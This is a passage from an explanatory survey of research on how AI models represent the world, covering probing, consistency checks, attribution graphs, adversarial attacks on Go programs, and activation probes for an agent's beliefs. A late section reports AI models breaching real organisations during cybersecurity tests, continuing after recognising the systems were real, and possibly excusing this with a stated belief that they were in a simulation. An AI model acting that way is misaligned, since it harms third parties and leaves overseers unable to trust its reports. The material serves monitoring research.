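The contrast was even sharper in Othello. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on 80% of about 140,000 real tournament games, keeping the rest for testing. On the 2024 tests, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for both distinction measures. The tournament network scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, only 5% of the tournament network's games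 stayed legal, compared with 97% for the other network.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that models learn more of a world's structure from random data than from real behaviour. This may be because random play visits situations that experts avoid. But the random datasets were also far larger, with 4.7 billion tokens of random walks against 120 million of shortest routes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of randomness from the effect of size.

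General-purpose language models showed similar failures on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set, so its compression score was only 0.21. The eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53. They date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

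All of these tests use only a model's outputs, and they require the true automaton. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, applied the same ideas to activations. If N and N′ are the sets of neurons active after two prompts that lead to different states, their distinction score is

1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

A transformer that wrote out its intermediate steps appeared to recover the automaton at the level of individual neurons on the tasks tested. The researchers still had to know the automaton to decide which prompts should match.

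### A good map and a lost driver

A model can make illegal turns because its internal map is bad or because it loses track of its position on a good map, and its outputs alone don't reveal which. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random walks and concluded that its map was good.

For each intersection, they computed a direction by averaging the model's activations there and subtracting the overall average. These directions let them identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its real position and adding the direction for another intersection one move from the goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

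The model's activations also represented the streets, though less clearly. The team injected the activation direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which other intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. A separate "compass" in the activations encoded the direction of the destination. When the team removed it, the model's turns were still legal, but it rarely reached distant destinations.

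Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to overlap among the directions that represent intersections, because the model fits more than 4,500 of them into a small part of its activations. Normally the signal for the taxi's true position is strong enough to dominate. That signal weakens when the taxi has been driving for a long time and is still far from its goal, which almost never happens in the training rides. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection.

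A pair of routes can fail the compression test even when the model correctly represents the intersection they share. The team inspected 146 pairs from the test and could identify the correct shared intersection from the model's activations in every one, including the 94 pairs that failed. The model lost track of its location later, during the long continuations. When the team kept the same routes but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

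If the model fails because it loses track of its location, giving it that information should help. The team added the correct intersection's direction after every move, and the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so about two thirds of the compression failures remained.

The defence doesn't apply to the other two taxi models, whose activations reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections by the same measure. The earlier position probes had reached 91% and 92% on these models. Those probes used a different method and averaged over all the positions in test rides, so the figures don't conflict, but they show how much better a model can look with one probe than with another.

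The two diagnoses call for different repairs. A model with false streets needs better knowledge of the city. A model that loses track of its position has sound knowledge but applies it to the wrong situation, much like the bakery agent when it confuses the sensors of two ovens.

Changing the training objective can improve both the share of street connections that can be read from a model and its compression score. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the taxi data to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared a model trained this way with an ordinary one of the same size. They could read 95% of the street connections from it, compared with 82% from the ordinary model, but its compression score was only slightly higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.52. *Toward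 Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several turns at once also raises compression scores.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

A model might represent a world correctly for the task it was trained on but ignore that representation when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an "inductive bias probe", which, despite its name, is a behavioural test that doesn't read activations.

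For Othello, the team gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1. They finetuned a model on a small set of move sequences with these labels, then recorded its predictions for other sequences, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that uses the board should give two sequences the same label if they lead to the same position. Let φ(x) be the position after sequence x, and let m_D(x) be the prediction after finetuning on dataset D. The two measures are

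R-IB = average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. R-IB is high if the model treats identical positions alike, and D-IB is high if it treats different ones differently. The team reports scores on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. One with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not taught the model to use the board for anything else.

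In the main example, from physics, the team trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then finetuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found nothing like this in the model's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best fit was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and each of four other samples gave a different formula. The program found Newton's law every time in the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

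*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Each token began training as an unrelated random vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear reading of the trained tokens explained 86% of the variation in real position, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The model therefore couldn't measure distances well enough to calculate a force that depends on them.

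Liu and colleagues gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. On a simplified version of the problem, it still did not calculate forces precisely. What it represented depended on how much of the orbit it could use:

- With the last 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect). They read the forces less well, at about 0.9.
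- With only the last two positions, the pattern reversed. The probes read the forces at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

The model with more context had in effect learned the older theory of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses without explaining why. It also predicted long orbits more accurately. This model would fail a test for Newton's forces even though its representation of the orbits is coherent. But its failure to learn the forces is still a gap, because an ellipse would be little use for predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

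### Many small rules

Othello-GPT might work out the board by combining many rules that each cover a few squares, rather than by a single procedure. One such rule might be that when a player who holds E4 plays C4, an opposing disc on D4 becomes that player's. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found such "bags of heuristics" inside networks trained on Othello and on mathematical tasks.

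The evidence for local rules is compatible with the evidence that the network represents the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then predicts legal moves from it. Local rules could carry out both steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't loop over the board as a conventional program would, so applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best it can do. If the rules cover every case, they produce a correct board. The network trained on random games came close to that on the compression and distinction tests.

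A model that relies on a collection of rules may fail where its training data was thin, because the rules may not cover those cases. A short general procedure would work as well on unusual positions as on common ones. Missing rules could explain the tournament network's collapse after a few random moves, but nobody has shown that they caused it.

Models may also learn only as much of the world as they need to predict which moves are legal. When Vafa and colleagues finetuned models to report the whole Othello board, the reported board was often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real one. They take this as a sign that the models group together positions with the same legal moves and never fully learn the board.

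Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi model but drew a more favourable conclusion. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to any other group's average. The model could still tell individual intersections apart. The grouping also gave some protection, since a model that mistakes one intersection for another in the same group will still make a legal turn and may recover its location.

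### The variable nobody labelled

Researchers can't train a probe for a property that nobody has thought to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work. They found the ellipses because they already knew Kepler's laws.

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty, and their linear probes failed to read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked.

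The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Suppose the network represents "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1 along some direction. A black disc is then represented as +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed direction can represent "black". The first team had chosen reasonable labels that didn't match the network's. They noticed that the network represented the discs only because they were already looking at the right squares and also tried a nonlinear probe.

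Othello-GPT at least represented the board. A sparse autoencoder can only break down what a model represents, so it won't reveal a variable the model lacks, such as the tray of oil in the bakery agent's oven.

The compression and distinction tests don't solve the problem either, because someone has to specify the states. Suppose a tester's automaton for the bakery includes temperature and time but not oil. Two histories that differ only in whether someone left the oil in the oven then lead to the same state. An agent that doesn't track the oil will treat them alike and pass. One that does will make different predictions for each, and the compression test will count this as an error.

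That false error could still be useful. If a model keeps treating two supposedly identical situations differently, the tester can look for a difference that the automaton leaves out. This works only when the model represents a variable that the tester has missed. If both lack the same variable, the model's answers and activations won't reveal it, and the first sign of the problem may be a failure in the real world.

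### Checks without an answer key

The compression test is one case of a more general method, in which the tester needs only a rule that the right answers must obey, not the answers themselves. Contrast-consistent search builds such a rule into a probe, but a tester can also apply one directly to a model's answers.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for models whose individual answers no human expert can grade. If x₁, x₂ and so on are related inputs and f is the model, the rule has the form

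P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where P is a relation between the inputs and Q is one that the correct answers must then satisfy. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it must give at least 50% to surviving the group stage. When a model breaks a rule like this, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

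Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move, but its estimate after that move was 0%.

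More calculation reduced these failures only slowly. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced them by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Deliberately looking for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on ordinary positions doesn't mean that serious errors are hard to find.

Consistency checks suit forecasts because nobody can grade a forecast until the event happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and Sudhir found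 that this measure correlated with the forecasts' accuracy once the outcomes were known.

Another way to test coherence is to have a model judge its own output. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) had models produce examples for a concept and later judge whether those examples fitted it. The score was twice the rate of disagreement, so 0 meant perfect agreement and 1 meant agreement no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, and the highest score means that a model contradicted itself in about a third of cases.

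### Consistent and wrong

Consistency checks miss a mistake that a model makes consistently, like the bakery agent's belief that its oven is 40 degrees cooler than it is. More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but that correlation is an average across forecasters and can't show whether any one answer is right.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common this kind of mistake is. They asked models each science or trivia question once in the ordinary way and 15 more times with some randomness. They called a mistake self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly.

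The team then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and the two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent mistakes | Self-consistent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Error probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Error probe with a second model's activations added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

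Semantic entropy did about as well as guessing on the self-consistent mistakes, and sometimes worse. The error probes still found some signal, but they had been trained on labelled mistakes of the same kind from the same set of questions. Their scores on self-consistent mistakes fell to 0.69–0.79 when they were trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse.

A second model helped because different models tend to be wrong about different things. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong, even though the two learned from much the same web pages. Other pairs of models may share more misconceptions.

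The improvement depended on the size of the second model. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, and adding those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.88. Developers can't count on that larger gain for their most capable model, because they may have no stronger model to compare it with.

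## Tracing a known wrong answer to its cause

Once a wrong answer is known, researchers can trace how the model produced it. They find the neurons or features that were active, guess which ones caused the mistake, suppress or amplify those, and check whether the answer changes. The result can show how to repair the model.

### Bible verses and rupees

In 2024 the research lab Transluce used this procedure on a mistake that many language models made at the time. Llama 3.1 8B said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Transluce's tool sorted the active neurons into groups by subject, including one group about the September 11 attacks and another about Bible verses. When Transluce suppressed the neurons in these two groups, the model answered correctly.

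A likely explanation is that the model partly treated the numbers as dates or verses. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. The model may therefore have misread what kind of number the question was about, rather than held a false belief about decimals.

A user of the same tool described a similar fix in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*. Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's. The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the correct answer of two.

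One corrected answer is weak evidence that the suppressed neurons caused the error. The question about 9.8 and 9.11 has only two possible answers, so any disturbance to the model might produce the right one. Researchers therefore need to suppress the same neurons on many questions and compare the results with those from suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons. They also need to check whether the suppression causes other errors, since a model without its verse neurons may no longer be able to put verses in order.

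### From active features to a graph

Many features are active on any prompt, and most have little to do with the answer. An attribution graph shows which ones influenced which others on the way to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They worked in four steps:

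1. They trained a "replacement model" to imitate the layers that process information within each token. It has 30 million features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder.
2. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to stand for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. They copied the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, from the original model.
3. They drew a node for each active feature and an edge for each influence of one feature on another. They then removed the parts that contributed little and grouped related features by hand.
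4. They returned to the original model, changed one group of features and compared the effect with what the graph predicted. To inhibit a feature with activation a, they set it to −k·a for some positive k.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. When the team inhibited the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

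The same method could distinguish between two causes of a wrong answer. Suppose the model had completed the original prompt with "Sacramento". Active California features would suggest that it had put Dallas in the wrong state, while active Texas features would suggest that it had the right state but the wrong capital.

### How a familiar name turns off "I don't know"

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study why a model sometimes invents an answer and sometimes declines to give one. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of such a person. A group of features the team labelled "can't answer" drove this reply. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the group.

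When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers had become active, and these inhibit the "can't answer" group.

Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose the "can't answer" group is active when its total input is positive. Every chat prompt adds 3, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and a very familiar name subtracts 6. The total is 5 for Batkin, so the model declines, and −3 for Jordan, so it answers.

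The team tested this account by changing the features. Activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them during the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Most of the interesting effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

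They then examined a mistake that nobody had planted. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and co-author of the interpretability study, it said it could not confidently name one.

Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. In the invented numbers, his name might subtract 4, leaving a total of −1, still low enough to turn off the default. When the team strongly inhibited those features, the "can't answer" group became more active, and the model eventually declined to name a paper.

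The model had treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer the question, which is a flaw in how it represents its own knowledge. The graph shows why the model answered at all, but gives less insight into why it chose that paper, which Lindsey and colleagues consider a reasonable guess for someone known for deep learning. Their intervention also didn't lead the model to name a paper that Karpathy did write.

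In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find similar features, which indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. By steering with these features, they could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

A model can recognize an entity even when the fact it has stored about that entity is false. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when it works in Arabic, and that steering its recognition features still affects this answer. A model with a firmly stored falsehood would probably activate its "known answer" features just as it would for a true fact, so its "can't answer" features would stay off and a researcher would see nothing unusual in the circuit.

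### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model computes. Some of the checks are also weaker than they look, because the team's method of intervening guarantees that some of the early effects will match the graph. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

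The method copies attention patterns without explaining them, so it may be poorly suited to errors where a model misreads a situation. If the bakery agent mistakes oven 2's sensor for oven 1's, the error may lie in which sensor reading the attention layers retrieve. A graph could show the wrong number influencing the reply, but not why the agent retrieved it.

In one medical example, Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her abdomen, and asked for one further symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

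In another case, about a tired man with swollen ankles, the model sensibly asked about chest pain. The swollen ankles activated features for heart failure, as expected. But features for a second diagnosis, acute coronary syndrome, also promoted the question, and the listed symptoms explained little of their activity. The team could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses or had simply learned that chest pain is an urgent thing to ask about. The difference matters because a model can give a good answer for a reason that would fail with the next patient.

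### A chess program that drops the right move

Tracing can also reveal that a network computed the right answer in an earlier layer but didn't output it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, the program whose rating of a position sometimes changes when the board is rotated. The researchers adapted the logit lens to read a move from each layer of the network. Play generally improved from layer to layer, but in some puzzles a middle layer produced the solution and the final output was a different move.

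The network still looked ahead normally in these "forgotten" puzzles. The researchers traced the failure to a learned preference for safe moves that overrode the calculation. When they steered the activations against safety-related concepts, the network solved most of the puzzles.

Favoring the safer move was a mistake by the standard the network was trained on. The researchers checked whether training had rewarded that move and found that the training target would have put almost all of its weight on the solution.

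A truth probe on the middle layers might have detected the solution even though the program played a different move. To repair the program, a developer would have to change how the network weighs its calculation against its habits, since teaching it the solution would add little. The developer would also need to know how often the same steering causes a wrong move in positions where the safe move is best.

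Commercial tools for this kind of work have a short history. At a 2025 conference, the interpretability company Goodfire showed how to find and steer a feature behind a Llama model's failure to keep something confidential. AI Engineer describes the result as narrow because it concerned one failure, and notes that Goodfire retired the demonstration's interface in February 2026.

### A cue the engineer doesn't suspect

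Each of these investigations began with a chosen prompt, and usually with a known error. The results can still be surprising. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to write rhyming poems by choosing the last word of each line only when it reached that word, but the graph showed that it represented possible rhymes before it began the line. They found this because they had chosen to study a poem. A researcher looking for an unknown flaw does not know which of countless prompts to study or which active features are suspicious.

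Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this difference on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. They ask whether she could discover this with explanation tools.

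To build such models, the team added a cue to the training images of one class. It was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For a cue that goes with class j, they measured

S = P(the model answers j after they add the cue | it did not answer j before)

They counted a model as relying on the cue if S was above 0.85. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every cue and class.

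They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that most affected the answer. Concept activation measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user names. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

Feature attribution worked fairly well if the team knew about the tag and used images that contained it. On hand X-rays, the highlighted areas had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map that marked only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But the methods also highlighted the tag for normal models that ignored it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that a normal model relied on the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

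An unsuspecting engineer might try only images without the tag. On those images, concept activation gave much the same results for flawed and normal models. The maps from three of the four attribution methods did differ between the two, with similarities below 0.4, but that would be little help to an engineer with only one model and no normal map for comparison.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for the flawed classifier.

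| Explanation shown | Not warned about cues | Warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had been warned and could test a named concept rejected the model.

These results concern small image models and older tools. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to compare explanation methods and argued that some may detect unknown cues after all. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jasmijn Bastings and others, who found that success depended on the task and the cue.

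The audits of language models with planted behaviours are a later, harder version of the same test. They fall between the two groups in the table because the auditors knew that a fault existed but not what it was.

### A ring of stones

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, had a serious flaw that nobody suspected, even though it had been in public use since 2019 and professionals used it to analyse their games. In Go, players place black and white stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it.

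Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to its weights. At first it won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the team blocked this with a hand-written rule and continued the search, the adversary found a more serious weakness.

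The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, enough to be much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of games to the adversary. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move, it still lost 72% of a 50-game sample.

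For most of such a game, KataGo predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win. It often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. This false belief about the board is visible in KataGo's own forecast, so a search for deception would find nothing.

A member of the team who plays Go at expert level learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. People have since used the same attack against several other Go programs.

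The search found the flaw without anyone having to guess it, because the rules of Go determine who wins each game, and the result showed whether the adversary's latest attempt had worked. A similar search could work for the bakery agent in a simulated bakery, where a program stores each oven's true temperature. Searching for errors in a model's beliefs about history or medicine is harder, because somebody has to check each suspected error against a reference.

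### What looking inside KataGo added

Working from the failing positions, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a position that contained a ring with those on a position in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. A channel is a group of neurons that compute the same thing at every point of the board. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

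This suggests where the error arises, but the team did not work out what the channels compute. The comparison also required the adversary to find the attack first, since nobody would have thought to build those pairs of positions without it.

A commenter under *Go has been un-solved* suggested that the network may count a group's adjacent empty points by passing information from stone to stone, a simple rule that would work in more than 99.9% of positions. If the stones form a ring, a count could travel all the way round and be added again, which would make the group look safer than it is. The commenter was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but it was a conjecture that they had not confirmed by tracing the circuit.

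Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) claim in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. They base this claim on how the programs play. But the channels at layer 26 respond when a ring breaks, so the network may detect some of the difference between intact and broken rings without using it correctly.

### Defences that stop only the last attack

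Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, already in use by the developers, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from hand-written ring positions. The second ran for nine rounds, and in each round a new adversary attacked KataGo and KataGo then trained against it. Both worked well against the attacks used in training. The team then trained new adversaries.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
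|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

The last of these adversaries used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. People find the various rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned each version separately.

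The gift attack exposed a different flaw. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. Although the network's input marks moves forbidden by this rule, its predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes, so it does not use that information.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the original attack still beat the new program when the program searched little, and that a retrained attack beat it even when it played at superhuman strength. The team now suspects the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent who tests its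 judgement of rings.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs lost to the original ring adversary less often. New adversaries easily defeated the other defences, so resistance to the original adversary is weak evidence that the flaw is gone. KataGo has since added support for transformers too. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how current versions of KataGo would do.

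## Reading what an agent takes its situation to be

Agents form many beliefs while they work. An agent may believe that a sensor belongs to oven 1, that the owner approved a change, that a backup exists, or that the system it is using is only a simulation. A false belief of this kind can do harm even if everything the agent learned in training is right.

These beliefs are often easier to check than beliefs about history or medicine, because computers keep records. A backup service lists the backups it has completed, an access system stores approvals, and a network log shows whether a machine has contacted the internet. If researchers could decode an agent's belief from its activations, a program could compare that belief with the record while the agent was still working.

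### Told that it was a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models mostly took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise.

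Three models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real in all four runs, but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

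Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and said that most of the models' actions were based on a false belief about their surroundings. On that account, a flawed world model led to harm without any deception.

In September, Anthropic qualified this account. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, but it had clear evidence to the contrary, and its actions were consistent with knowing that the internet was real. It continued even when researchers edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company as regretting its strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". A model that writes such a belief in its reasoning could be sincerely mistaken or could be excusing something it knows to be wrong, so researchers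 would like to read the belief from its activations.

### Propositional probes

Suppose the bakery agent reads that the backup of the recipes succeeded and the backup of the orders failed. A probe that detects "orders" and "succeeded" in the activations can't show whether the agent has connected the two. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method that recovers such connections.

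They used short texts about two people, each with a name, a country, a favourite food and an occupation. From the activations of Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, they tried to recover six propositions per text, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The method has four steps:

1. Find the words. For each value on a list, such as each country, the team averaged the activations that represent it and subtracted the average for the whole list, which gives a direction u. A token's activation Z counts as the country with the highest u·Z, or as no country if every score is below a threshold.
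2. Separate the word from its connections. Earlier work had found that an activation is roughly a sum of two parts. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the activation for Alice is f(Alice) + b₀ and the one for Bob is f(Bob) + b₁. The f part represents the name, and the b part marks which country goes with it. The activations for Laos and Peru have matching b parts of their own.
3. Find the directions that carry the connections. The team moved the b parts to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a small change x to a name and y to a country, with opposite changes to the other pair, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of the right answers. The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∂²F/∂x∂y, shows which pairs of changes restore the connection. The strongest 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough.
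4. Match the words. If U contains those 50 directions and S their strengths, two activations have the similarity d(Z₁, Z₂) = Z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z₂. Each country, food and occupation goes to the name with the highest similarity.

The model also uses these directions. When the team swapped the corresponding parts of two people's activations, the model's answers swapped too.

When propositions are built from parts, a researcher working with 60 names and 14 countries needs 74 directions instead of a separate probe for each of 840 possible statements. But someone still has to list the names and countries. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that earlier probes for whole propositions were far from an open-ended method that could reveal thoughts nobody had anticipated, and that Feng and colleagues only partly remove this limit.

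### Right inside, wrong outside

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on stories and Spanish translations. They compared the probes with asking the model about each person. The score is the number of correct propositions recovered divided by the number of distinct propositions in the recovered and true sets combined. For example, recovering five of six true propositions plus one false one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

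| Test | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

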